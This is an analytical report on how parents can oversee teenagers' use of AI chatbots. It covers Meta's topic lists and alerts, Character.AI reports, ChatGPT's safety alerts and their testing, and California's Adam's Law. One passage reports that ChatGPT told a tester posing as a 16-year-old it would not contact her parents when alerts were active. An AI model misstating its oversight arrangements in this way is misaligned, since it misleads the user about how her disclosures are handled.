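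Monitoring may also work even when parents learn nothing from it. In *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, Aks, Schwarz-Torres and colleagues (2025) accept that parents learn mostly from what their children tell them. But they give the example of a parent who switches on location tracking and never opens the app. The teenager may still stay away from certain places because the parent could check.

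Aks and colleagues found three studies that tested how much of the link between monitoring and teenagers' behaviour was explained by what parents knew. Where they could calculate a share, it was between 6% and 34%. The rest may reflect the effect of being watched or other differences between families. Two of the three studies measured monitoring and knowledge at the same time, so they couldn't show which came first.

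If Aks and colleagues are right, a log could change what a teenager types even if nobody reads it. It might discourage a boy from asking how to buy drugs and, equally, Nora from mentioning her lunches.

A full log can record a child's private thoughts without the child's help if the child doesn't know that a parent has access, or doesn't mind. Supporters of full logs could therefore argue that Stattin and Kerr's finding no longer applies, because parents in 2000 had few ways to find things out except from their children. But a child who does mind can delete chats, use another account or leave things out. The log then contains only what the child is willing for a parent to see, so the parent is relying on disclosure again.

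### From access to noticing

Access to the log helps a child only if the parent reads the right conversation, understands it and responds well. A full log contains every worrying message the child typed and didn't delete, so a parent could in principle catch them all. But suppose she reads only half of the worrying conversations in time and recognises the problem in half of those, so that she catches a quarter overall. If she responds well to half of the problems she recognises, one worrying conversation in eight leads to useful help. These fractions are invented, because none of the studies measured them, but they show how quickly the benefit of complete access can shrink.

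Full logs probably help most when a parent already has a specific worry. One parent in Berkane's sample searched a child's phone after the child had self-harmed, and found a companion app. In a case like this, a full log can show how long the trouble has lasted and whether the child has mentioned a plan.

To understand a conversation, a parent often needs information that isn't in the log. The child is usually the best person to supply it, but few parents seem to ask. Berkane's team cite a survey by Liu, Wang and Yip in which only about a fifth of parents had discussed appropriate AI use with their child in the previous six months.

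A parent can also respond badly to what she finds. If she reads sexual messages and deletes the app, she may cut off the only place where her son talked about being lonely. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall report that angry reactions don't seem to help when teenagers admit to misconduct. They also describe a study of Swedish teenagers in which those under restrictive monitoring tended to feel overcontrolled, and those who felt overcontrolled tended to break more rules, show more symptoms of depression and have lower self-esteem. That study was correlational too, so the restrictions may partly have been a reaction to problems that were already growing.

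Reading the log also creates a problem that asking Nora would not. Once Nora's mother has read about the missed lunches, she can admit how she knows or pretend she noticed that Nora looks tired. If she admits it, Nora may tell the chatbot less. If she pretends and Nora finds out, Nora may tell both the chatbot and her mother less.

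## Meta's topic lists for parents

Meta includes its chatbot, Meta AI, in Facebook and Instagram. Since April 2026, parents who supervise a teenager's account have been able to see a list of the subjects the teenager asked Meta AI about in the past seven days, but not the questions or answers. The teenager can see the same list, so parents don't have to hide what they have seen.

### How the lists work

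Software sorts the teenager's prompts into sub-topics, each of which belongs to one of 16 main topics, such as "School", "Relationships" or "Vehicles". The parent sees the main topics. Meta's examples include a coding question ("Technology"), a question about an after-school snack ("Lifestyle") and one about comforting a friend whose siblings ignore him ("Relationships"). The list shows at most ten topics, and Meta doesn't explain which ones are left out if a teenager's prompts cover more. If all the prompts are very short, such as "hey, whatsup?", the parent may see only a note that no topics are available yet.

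Parents can tap a topic to see its sub-topics, but Meta shows all of them, whichever one the teenager asked about. If Nora asks about a sprained ankle, her mother can open "Health and Well-being" and find physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery. She can't tell which of the four Nora asked about.

According to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026), the lists at first covered Facebook, Messenger and Instagram in five countries, with a separate list for each app. In October Meta added its standalone Meta AI app (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) describes supervision of that app as global. A parent who checks only the Instagram list could miss what their teen asked about in Messenger.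 None of the lists covers other companies' chatbots, such as ChatGPT.

A parent who sees a worrying topic can't open the conversation behind it. Meta suggests talking to the teenager instead, and offers questions it wrote with the Cyberbullying Research Center. It advises parents to look at the list with their teenager and not to react with alarm. One suggested question is whether the teenager will show the parent how they use AI. A teenager who agreed might reveal far more than the list does, and would choose what to show.

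Parents can also limit the time their teenager spends on the apps, to as little as 15 minutes a day according to Meta's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025). A stricter setting called Limited Content makes Meta AI decline more kinds of prompt. These controls are imprecise. For example, a time limit on Instagram also cuts off a teenager's messages to friends. When Meta announced its parental controls for AI, it did not plan to let parents switch off the assistant itself (Fortune, 2025).

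Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, objects that the lists make parents, rather than Meta, responsible for safety, according to Android Central's *Meta gives parents a way to see what their teens are asking*. The objection has some force, because a parent who sees only a topic often knows too little to act.

### One week of prompts

Suppose Nora types eight prompts into Meta AI in one week. The table lists each prompt, its probable topic based on Meta's published categories, and a harmless prompt that would probably fall under the same topic. Meta's software might sort some of them differently.

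| Nora's prompt | Likely topic | Harmless prompt with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the Weimar Republic collapse? | Academics | How does photosynthesis work? |
| Why do I keep waking up at 3 a.m.? | Health and Well-being | How long does a sprained ankle take to heal? |
| Is it safe to fast for three days? | Health and Well-being | How much water should I drink on a long run? |
| Which snacks have almost no calories? | Lifestyle | How do I ice a birthday cake? |
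| I think I like girls. How do I tell my best friend? | Relationships | How do I stop arguing with my brother? |
| Write a message to a man of 24 I met online, saying I'll meet him | Writing | Write a thank-you letter to my grandmother |
| Which bus goes to the shopping centre on Saturday night? | Travel | How early should we get to the airport? |
| cant do this anymore | Possibly none | hey, what's up? |

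Nora's mother would see six topics: Academics, Health and Well-being, Lifestyle, Relationships, Writing and Travel. The mother of a girl who typed only the prompts in the right-hand column would see the same list.

Nora's health is the only concern a parent could recognise from the topics, and only faintly. Her questions about sleep and fasting appear under a single heading. Her question about snacks makes the one about fasting more worrying, but it appears under "Lifestyle", which also covers fashion, parties and animals. Her plan to meet an adult stranger is probably the most urgent matter of the week, but it is listed as "Writing" and "Travel". Her last message might not appear at all.

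### What a topic can give away

The same list could still expose something Nora wants to keep private. "Relationships" covers friendships, families, couples and self-identity. A father who already suspects that his daughter is gay might take the topic as confirmation, and if he taps on it he will see "self-identity." He would see the same words if she had asked only about arguing with her brother. Because the topic is so broad, Nora can offer an innocent explanation, but teenagers can also come under suspicion for questions they never asked.

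Health topics create a similar difficulty. If a boy asks where to get tested for a sexually transmitted infection, his mother may see "Health and Well-being" and ask whether he is ill. He then has to tell her, lie or refuse to answer. A girl who asks about her asthma may have to convince her parents that she hasn't been asking about drugs.

A topic appears on the parent's list even if Meta AI declined to answer. This makes sense for safety, since the questions a chatbot refuses are often the ones that would worry a parent. But Meta AI won't engage in sexual conversations with teenagers, so a teenager with an embarrassing question about sex might get no useful answer and still have to explain the topic to a parent.

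Because teenagers can see their own topics, they can learn how the software sorts what they type. Nora might discover that a question about fasting counts as "Writing" if she presents it as research for a short story. A teenager could use this to hide something or just to have some privacy.

### What makes a topic list informative

How much a parent learns from a topic list depends heavily on how broad its categories are. Suppose that 2% of teenagers have an eating disorder, and that in a given week 90% of those teenagers and 40% of others ask something that counts as "Health and Well-being". Only about 4% of the teenagers with that topic on their list would have an eating disorder, so a parent who saw it would learn very little about whether their child had one.

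Now suppose Meta added a narrower topic, "Eating and body image", which 60% of the affected teenagers and 3% of the others triggered. About 29% of the teenagers with that topic would have an eating disorder, which is enough for a parent to take it seriously. But the topic would miss more of the affected teenagers. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate a real trade-off, in which a narrower topic is more useful to the parent because it reveals more about the child.

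Meta's description suggests that a single prompt is enough to put a topic on the list, which lets sorting errors build up. If the software wrongly put 1% of prompts under "Health and Well-being", and the errors were independent, the topic would have a 63% chance of appearing on the list after a teenager typed 100 prompts about other things (1 − 0.99^100). Requiring two prompts would cut the chance to about 26%, but a single question about fasting would then no longer put the topic on the list.

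As Meta describes them, the lists don't show how often a topic came up, so one question about sleep looks the same as 50. Nora's mother also sees only the past seven days, so to notice a change she would have to remember or write down earlier lists. A mark beside any topic that had become much more common would help her more than a longer list and reveal less than an exact count.

Neither Meta nor any outside researcher appears to have published figures on how accurately the software sorts prompts. Researchers could test this fairly simply by typing several hundred prompts on known subjects into supervised test accounts and checking them against the resulting lists. The prompts would need to include slang, misspellings and languages other than English, since software that sorts carefully written questions accurately might make more mistakes with the way teenagers write.

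### The self-harm alerts

In July 2026 Meta began to alert parents when a teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) describes a separate AI system that flags conversations in which a teenager clearly refers to hurting themselves, even subtly. A person then reviews every flagged conversation. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent anyway and accepts that some alerts will be false alarms.

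When a teenager discusses self-harm with Meta's AI, the parent gets a notification and expert advice on how to raise the subject, but not the teenager's exact message, according to Constantin's *Meta will alert parents to teens' self-harm chats with AI* (2026). Meta started with parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and planned to expand worldwide by the end of 2026. The News International's *Meta to alert parents if teens discuss self-harm with AI* (2026) reports that the alerts also cover conversations on Facebook and Horizon, Meta's virtual reality platform.

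On the topic list, Nora's message "cant do this anymore" might appear as "Health and Well-being" or not at all. If the detection system flagged it, a reviewer could check whether she meant her history essay or her life, and Meta's policy would be to alert her mother if this remained unclear. From the alert, her mother would know what the worry was and have some idea of what to say, but a stranger would have read Nora's conversation.

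The alerts cover suicide and self-harm, so they would not flag Nora's plan to meet a 24-year-old man, and they probably would not flag her question about fasting. For both, her mother would still see only the topics "Writing", "Travel" and "Health and Well-being".

Meta had already built a similar alert for searches on Instagram, which it extended to Facebook in October, according to Engadget's *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (2026). A parent gets a search alert only after the teenager searches for such terms several times within a short period. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) explains that needless notifications could make the alerts less useful overall. Meta describes no such requirement for chats, which is reasonable because a sentence to a chatbot usually reveals more about a person's intentions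 than a search term does. Meta told families before the search alerts began, but its announcement of the chat alerts doesn't mention whether a teenager learns when one is sent.

Meta hasn't said how many chat alerts it sends, how long the human review takes, or how many alerts are mistaken. Outsiders have looked more closely at ChatGPT's safety alerts to parents than at Meta's.

Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when a Meta AI user of any age seems at imminent risk of suicide. In 2025 it made more than 19,000 such contacts based on activity on Facebook and Instagram. Extending them to Meta AI could help teenagers whose parents never set up supervision, since the topic lists and parental alerts don't cover them.

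### Character.AI's activity reports

Character.AI took a different approach in March 2025 with a feature called Parental Insights. It sends parents a weekly email showing their teenager's average daily time on the app, the characters the teenager talked to most, and the time spent with each, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). The email contains only this metadata, with no text from the chats or list of subjects.

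Metadata can be more informative than a topic. If Nora's mother learned that Nora spent 90 minutes a day with a character called "Therapist", she would have good reason to think Nora was relying on it for support. Meta's list might show only "Health and Well-being", whether Nora had asked one question or talked every night. Time spent is especially useful for noticing dependence, which parents otherwise have to infer from signs such as lost sleep.

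A character's name can also mislead. A teenager can act out a romance with a cartoon wizard or talk about homework with a character called "Boyfriend". The email would give no sign that a chatbot had encouraged a child to hurt herself, and a short conversation about suicide might add only five minutes to the weekly total.

The teenager has to switch the reports on and enter the parent's email address, and Futurism called the feature "absurdly easy" to bypass. A teenager with something to hide is unlikely to invite a parent, so the reports probably reach the families that need them least. But a teenager who does send the invitation knows what the parent will receive and has agreed to it, so the reports are less likely to damage trust than secret access to a log.

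The reports now cover much less than they did at launch. According to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended chats with its characters on 25 November 2025. The commissioner still lists the parental reports among the app's features. Teenagers can use the characters to make videos, stories and streams, so the reports may tell parents how long a child spends on those. A buyer of the bankrupt company may have to decide whether to keep sending the reports.

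## ChatGPT's safety alerts to parents

OpenAI sends parents only alerts, while Meta also gives them topic lists. A parent who links a ChatGPT account to a teenager's cannot see the conversations or their subjects, and hears from OpenAI only when something may be seriously wrong. The parent therefore depends on OpenAI's filter, and outsiders have little evidence of how well it works.

### From a linked account to an alert

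To link ChatGPT accounts, a parent sends a teenager an invitation by text or email, which the teenager must accept. The teenager can also send the invitation. A parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian. OpenAI turns alerts on by default for linked accounts, though it may take a few hours after linking before it can send any.

Software then scans what Nora types. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among the tools the company uses to find violence and other misuse. It is less clear what Nora would have to write to set off an alert. When Engadget asked which conversations about eating disorders would trigger one, OpenAI said only that any sign of possible "serious self-harm" could.

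If the software flags a message about self-harm or eating, a trained reviewer reads it before anyone contacts Nora's mother. OpenAI's head of youth and families told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt (*Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*). Josh Golin of Fairplay doubted that OpenAI had hired enough people to do this thoroughly and wanted to know how many chats they reviewed each day.

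The alert arrives by email, text message or push notification. It briefly describes the type of concern and may point to sources of help, but it contains none of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff can't supply a transcript. Testers received one alert that the child had discussed "behaviors that may be associated with disordered eating", with no indication of when. Nora's mother couldn't tell from such a message whether Nora had skipped lunch for a week or had been making herself sick for a year.

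Either Nora or her mother can end the alerts at any time by unlinking their accounts, but OpenAI tells her mother if Nora does it. Nora could avoid the alerts without her mother being notified by opening a second account and claiming to be an adult. OpenAI has software that estimates users' ages, but it didn't catch Common Sense Media's testers, who sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Even though the testers wrote in some prompts that the user was 13, ChatGPT never moved the accounts into its teenage version.

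OpenAI may also contact the police. In early September 2025, it did not refer self-harm cases to them, for privacy reasons, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Later that month, it said it might involve them for users under 18 "in rare cases of acute distress", as CBS News' *OpenAI says it is rolling out new safety measures for ChatGPT users* reported. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) gives the example of an imminent threat to life when the company can't reach a parent. A linked account might therefore prevent a police visit, because OpenAI could try to reach the parent first.

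### From self-harm to violence and eating disorders

OpenAI launched the alerts on 29 September 2025, after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company over ChatGPT's part in his death. At first the alerts covered only self-harm. OpenAI expected some false alarms and thought it "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent.

On 13 July 2026 OpenAI added notices that tell a linked parent when it bans a teenager's account for violent activity. In an update of that date to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of the launch announcement, OpenAI says the notices are not meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. Until then, the alerts had told parents only about danger to their own child. Driscoll and colleagues found that many parents also want to know about danger to others.

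On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version of the chatbot for users aged 13 to 17 and said parents would also receive notices about eating disorders. The notices did not go live until 10 September, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, so for more than three weeks a parent who had read the announcement might have relied on an alert that didn't exist. By the end of November, OpenAI was also introducing notices for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends an account over a serious concern about violence.

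Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Engadget that she favoured the eating-disorder alerts because in one of the most effective treatments for teenagers, parents help restore their child's weight with coaching from a therapist. She accepted that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the problem. Golin thought OpenAI should have tried the alerts on a small group first to see whether they helped teenagers. That would have been sensible, since even an accurate alert can start an argument at home.

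Each type of alert also has gaps that a parent could easily overlook. The eating-disorder notices cover ordinary chats but not ChatGPT Work or Codex, two modes for longer tasks and programming. The notices about ended conversations don't cover voice mode. OpenAI lists no alert for signs of psychosis, for drug use, or for a plan like Nora's to meet a 24-year-old man she knows only online.

### Common Sense Media's tests

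Common Sense Media first tested the alerts in November 2025. Its testers sent messages that explicitly mentioned suicide and self-harm. The alerts took from 24 to more than 48 hours to reach the parent's account, and sometimes none came.

It tested them again in 2026, before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. In one part of the testing, testers spent weeks sending prompts about mental health from two accounts, one before the launch and one after, each registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts should receive a crisis resource in response, such as a helpline number.

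In the other part, testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent before starting a conversation. They played four invented teenagers. Amara, 14, lived with an abusive father and asked for a plan to end her life. Priya, 13, wanted to know how to cut herself more deeply, and later disguised the question as one about cooking. Vivian, 17, was restricting her food and had fainted after sports practice. Elise, 16, was purging up to twice a day and hiding it from her family. Conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and every one included explicit disclosures.

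| | Long-used account before launch | Long-used account after launch | New linked accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | 1 | 1 | More than a dozen |
| Material | 990 prompts | 450 prompts | Conversations of up to an hour |
| Prompts judged to warrant a crisis resource | 541 | 251 | Not counted this way |
| Alerts to the parent | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic | No alerts |

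OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts, and it added this information to its help page. Common Sense Media checked its new accounts and found that testers had linked some for less than three hours and others for more. It stood by its conclusions because the accounts linked for more than three hours had produced no alerts either.

OpenAI gave a slightly different explanation to the press. A representative said that the delay occurs while the company verifies the identity of the parent asking to link, which can take several hours, and that once the accounts are linked, OpenAI sends alerts in less than an hour, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Such checks are reasonable, because a stranger who linked to a child's account would learn when the child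 was most vulnerable. But the testers say their accounts were linked before any conversation began. If the checks come before linking, as the representative said, they can't explain the lack of alerts afterwards. The help page puts the delay after linking, which could explain the lack of alerts for the newest accounts.

Common Sense Media's tests don't establish its inference that alerts depend on a long history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious any one message is. If true, this would be a serious flaw, because a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a plan for suicide without triggering an alert. In the tests, however, the long-used accounts were paid and the new ones were free, so history wasn't the only difference between them. One alert also came from a test on 28 August, three days after that round of testing began, which left little time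 for a long history to build up. Vivian's and Elise's conversations could have triggered an eating-disorder alert only after 10 September, when those alerts went live.

Even so, the new accounts are strong evidence that a parent can't count on an alert after a first disclosure. The mixed result of the Center for Countering Digital Harm's test in October 2026 also supports this. Common Sense Media found that some AI mental health apps for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. Those apps have far fewer users to monitor than ChatGPT, but they show that a faster response is possible.

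### Why two alerts for 251 prompts is not a recall rate

Recall here is the share of teenagers in trouble whose parents are alerted, not the share of messages that trigger an alert. If Nora writes 40 messages about suicide in one evening, a single alert is enough to bring her mother to her door, and the other 39 messages aren't misses. Dividing the two later alerts by the 251 serious prompts therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT catches less than 1% of crises.

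The 251 prompts also covered many conditions, including psychosis and depression, and OpenAI doesn't offer alerts for all of them. A prompt can deserve a helpline number without being serious enough to justify telling a parent. If we count topics instead of prompts, the conversations on the later account included two that the alerts are meant to cover, suicide or self-harm and disordered eating, and the parent was notified about both. Recall would then be 100%, but that figure is no more believable than 1% because it is based on one account.

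The new accounts come closer to measuring recall, since each one represented a separate teenager in danger. Suppose that 12 of them were eligible for alerts and that each had the same independent chance of triggering one. If that chance were 22%, there would be about a one-in-20 chance that none of the 12 triggered an alert (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so a recall much above 22% would be hard to reconcile with the result. This limit depends on how many accounts had passed the three-hour mark. If only six had, it would be about 39%. Both figures are rough, because the testers used only four personas and similar conversations probably succeed or fail together.

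A repeat alert can still be useful. No further alert followed either of the later ones, although the testers kept writing about suicide, self-harm and eating. A mother who had talked to Nora after the first alert might take the lack of further alerts as a sign that the talk had helped.

### False alarms and missed cases

OpenAI could catch more teenagers in danger by alerting parents to weaker signs, but this would also worry many more families needlessly. In a note to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

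Suppose that 1,000,000 teenagers have linked accounts and that 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are at risk of suicide in a given week. If the filter has a recall of 90%, it flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. If it also flags 1% of the other 998,500 teenagers, it adds 9,985 false flags. Precision is then 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985), or about 12%. If OpenAI passed every flag to the parents, about seven in eight alerts would be false.

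Human reviewers can remove most of the false flags. If they judge nine out of ten flagged teenagers correctly, whether or not the teenager is at risk, they would pass on 1,215 of the 1,350 true flags and 999 of the 9,985 false ones. OpenAI could instead raise the filter's threshold. This might, for example, cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, but also cut recall from 90% to 60%.

| | Real cases that reach a parent | False alarms that reach a parent | Real cases missed | Precision |
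|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 1,350 | 9,985 | 150 | 12% |
| Filter and human review | 1,215 | 999 | 285 | 55% |
| Higher threshold alone | 900 | 999 | 600 | 47% |
| Higher threshold and human review | 810 | 100 | 690 | 89% |

In this example, review is a better way to cut false alarms than raising the threshold. Both leave parents with the same number of false alarms, but review misses fewer than half as many teenagers. However, if each flag took five minutes to read, reviewing 11,335 flags a week would take about 945 hours, or 24 full-time staff, not counting extra cover for nights and weekends. With the higher threshold, four people could review all the flags. A company that promised an answer within the hour and had too few reviewers would be tempted to raise the threshold, and parents would have no way to notice.

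Review also intrudes on teenagers' privacy. In the example, strangers at OpenAI would read something private from nearly 10,000 teenagers a week who were not at risk. Schools that scan students' accounts have the same problem with false alarms. Meta has chosen to alert parents even when its reviewers are unsure.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of all ChatGPT users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that the estimate might change materially. The example uses this figure, but the rate among teenagers could be higher or lower. If it were 0.3%, the example's filter would have a precision of about 21%. The other numbers in the example are invented because OpenAI hasn't published the recall or false-positive rate of its alerts.

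Eating disorders are much more common, so they present a different difficulty. Fitzsimmons-Craft cited a 2023 meta-analysis in which 22% of children and adolescents screened positive for disordered eating. If all of them revealed it to ChatGPT, the same filter would flag 198,000 teenagers correctly and 7,800 by mistake, so about 96% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI would then have to decide which of nearly 200,000 real problems were serious enough to mention to a parent, and Nora's week of missed lunches might well not be.

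### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The Logic, a Canadian news site, reported that the conversations referred to gun violence and that staff debated whether to tell the police.

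OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but didn't report it to the police. The company told the police about a user only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, Newsday reported, and OpenAI's reviewers had found no credible or imminent planning. Employees contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting.

The software and the reviewers had both identified the account, so a more sensitive filter would have made no difference. OpenAI did not tell the police because the account fell short of its threshold for a referral. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI would consider a referral, and mental health and behavioural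 experts now helped with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria.

O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it found this account only after her name became public. The company promised to improve that system, periodically reassess its automated thresholds and set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.

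OpenAI had changed its criteria "several months" before the letter, but did not answer when Global News asked for the date (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). The date matters because, if the change came before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, and apparently did not do so in this case. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reported that in March the minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year.

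We know about this account only because its owner carried out the shooting, so the case alone is not enough to show that the threshold should be lower. We would also need to know how many people wrote similar things and hurt nobody. Suppose OpenAI banned 10,000 accounts for violence in a year and two of their owners went on to attack someone. A rule of reporting every ban would send the police after 9,998 other people. Those numbers are invented, but attacks like this one are so rare that the real proportion would probably be very lopsided too.

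Canadians disagreed about the remedy. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wanted a national minimum standard for reporting, and argued that companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds when they face no consequences for missing them. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argued for more openness from AI companies rather than a lower bar for calling the police. Eby's standard would make reporting consistent across companies, but officials would still have to choose the threshold, and they could hardly choose well without the figures that more openness would provide. The province's privacy commissioner has been investigating, and in October OpenAI asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review the commissioner's demand for certain documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

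The ban notices that OpenAI introduced in July 2026 let it tell a teenager's parent about a violent conversation that doesn't meet its threshold for contacting the police. If the conversation turns out to be a bad joke, an email to a parent does less harm than sending armed officers to the home. The parent may also know things that OpenAI doesn't, such as whether there is a gun in the house. But the link between parent and teenager accounts ends when OpenAI identifies the user as 18, which was Van Rootselaar's age at the time of the shooting. Adults can name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may notify about a risk of suicide but not about violence.

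### What alerts keep private

An alert system keeps most teenagers' conversations private from their parents. In the example with human review, about 2,200 parents in a million would get an alert in a given week. The other 997,800 would learn nothing about what their children had asked, and nearly all of those children would be in no danger. If Nora asks how to tell her best friend that she likes girls, her mother sees nothing, whereas Meta's list would show her the word "Relationships".

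This privacy may also weaken the chilling effect, because a teenager risks exposure only for remarks that might save her life if her parents knew about them. Nobody seems to have tested whether teenagers write more freely under alerts than under full logs, but such a result would fit the finding that parents learn most from what their children choose to tell them.

ChatGPT can also encourage teenagers to tell an adult themselves. Common Sense Media's testers ran 201 prompts that warranted a crisis response before and after the launch of the teenage version. The share of replies that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, but the share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, so ChatGPT served teenagers without a trusted adult less well.

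Safety alerts are fair only if the teenager understands how they work. On a linked account with alerts switched on, ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact her parents. A girl who believed this might disclose something she would otherwise have kept to herself, and then learn that OpenAI had emailed her mother. The alert might save her life, but she would be unlikely to confide in ChatGPT again.

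An alert can also reach the wrong person. Amara's persona told ChatGPT that her father would kill her if it contacted him. Because each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, OpenAI could not have notified anyone else in the family. The company could let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, much as adults can choose a trusted contact.

### What parents cannot check

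The main weakness of alerts is that a parent can't see what the filter missed. How much a week without an alert should reassure Nora's mother depends on the filter's recall, the share of real problems it flags. Suppose she thinks there's a 20% chance that Nora has a serious problem, that Nora would mention it to ChatGPT if she did, and that the filter wrongly flags 1% of teenagers who have no such problem. If recall is 90%, a week without an alert should lower her estimate to about 2%. If recall is 20%, it should lower it only to about 17%. Since OpenAI doesn't publish the filter's recall, she can't tell which case applies. Torney and Radesky warned for this reason in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that unreliable alerts may give parents a false sense of safety.

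A full log would let a mother who was already worried check the conversations. For a parent with no reason to look, even a filter that catches one crisis in five is better than nothing, as long as she doesn't assume it catches them all.

OpenAI sends alerts only for linked accounts, so the many parents who haven't linked one will never get an alert. Golin told Engadget that most parents don't use such tools, partly because companies make them hard to find. Torney and Radesky noted that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many parents have linked an account. If one teenager in five had a linked account, a filter that caught 90% of cases would protect only 18% of the teenagers at risk. OpenAI didn't explain to Engadget what it would do about a dangerous conversation on an unlinked account. In California, Adam's Law adds a legal duty to notify parents.

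OpenAI could fix some of these faults without showing parents any conversations. Common Sense Media wants each alert to include the time of the conversation and a few more details, and wants OpenAI to publish what triggers an alert and how quickly it should arrive. With the time, a parent would know whether an alert concerns last night or last week. OpenAI could also let outside testers run several hundred linked accounts a year and publish how many produced an alert within an hour. Nora's mother would then know roughly how much a week without alerts should reassure her.

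## Adam's Law: what California lets parents, auditors and researchers see

OpenAI and Meta currently decide for themselves when to alert a parent. In California they will have to follow state rules from 1 July 2027, when most of the duties in SB 1119, or Adam's Law (chapter 190 of the 2026 statutes), begin. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, along with 12 other bills on children's online safety, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). The law is named after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide.

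The law covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can count too, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft. The law exempts chatbots that employers provide only to their staff. A company must either determine each user's age or protect all users as if they were under 18, as Eichen and Leong explain in *Adam's Law* (2026).

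### A different view for each overseer

The table shows who gets what under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces. The last row comes from SB 243, a 2025 California law.

| Overseer | What the overseer gets | When |
|---|---|---|
| Parent with a linked account | An alert in some emergencies | From 1 July 2027 |
| Independent auditor | The company's documents about its safety measures | First audit usually due by 1 January 2029, then every two years |
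| Attorney general | The company's summary of the audit; the full report only for cause | Summary within 30 business days of the company receiving the audit |
| Researchers | Only what the public gets | No separate access |
| Public | A high-level summary of the audit, and the company's child safety policy | Summary within 90 days of the company receiving the audit |
| Office of Suicide Prevention | A report with no personal information about users | Every year from 1 July 2027 |

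None of these overseers automatically gets a full log, unlike parents under the federal CHATBOT Act. But a Californian parent may be able to get one by asking, because Adam's Law still lets parents request a child's personal information under the state's general privacy law. That could include a 16-year-old's chats.

The auditor checks whether the company has the required policies and follows them. She can see "all documentation reasonably necessary" for this, though the company may make her read it on its premises and forbid her to copy it. The law doesn't specify whether the documentation includes conversations. If the company's policy is that a person reviews every flagged chat, she could confirm this from staff records, but those records wouldn't show which chats the software had missed. Her report must cover any tests the company ran on its safety measures, but the law doesn't require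 the company to measure what share of the cases that should trigger an alert actually do.

The attorney general sees less than the auditor and receives a summary that the company writes. A company officer vouches for the summary's accuracy, though not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general needs a reason to request the full report, and the company may still redact trade secrets from it. Complaints from the public might provide such a reason, and the attorney general must set up a system for receiving them by 2028. Companies with yearly revenue below $500 million don't need an audit until 2032, so most specialised companion apps are probably exempt until then.

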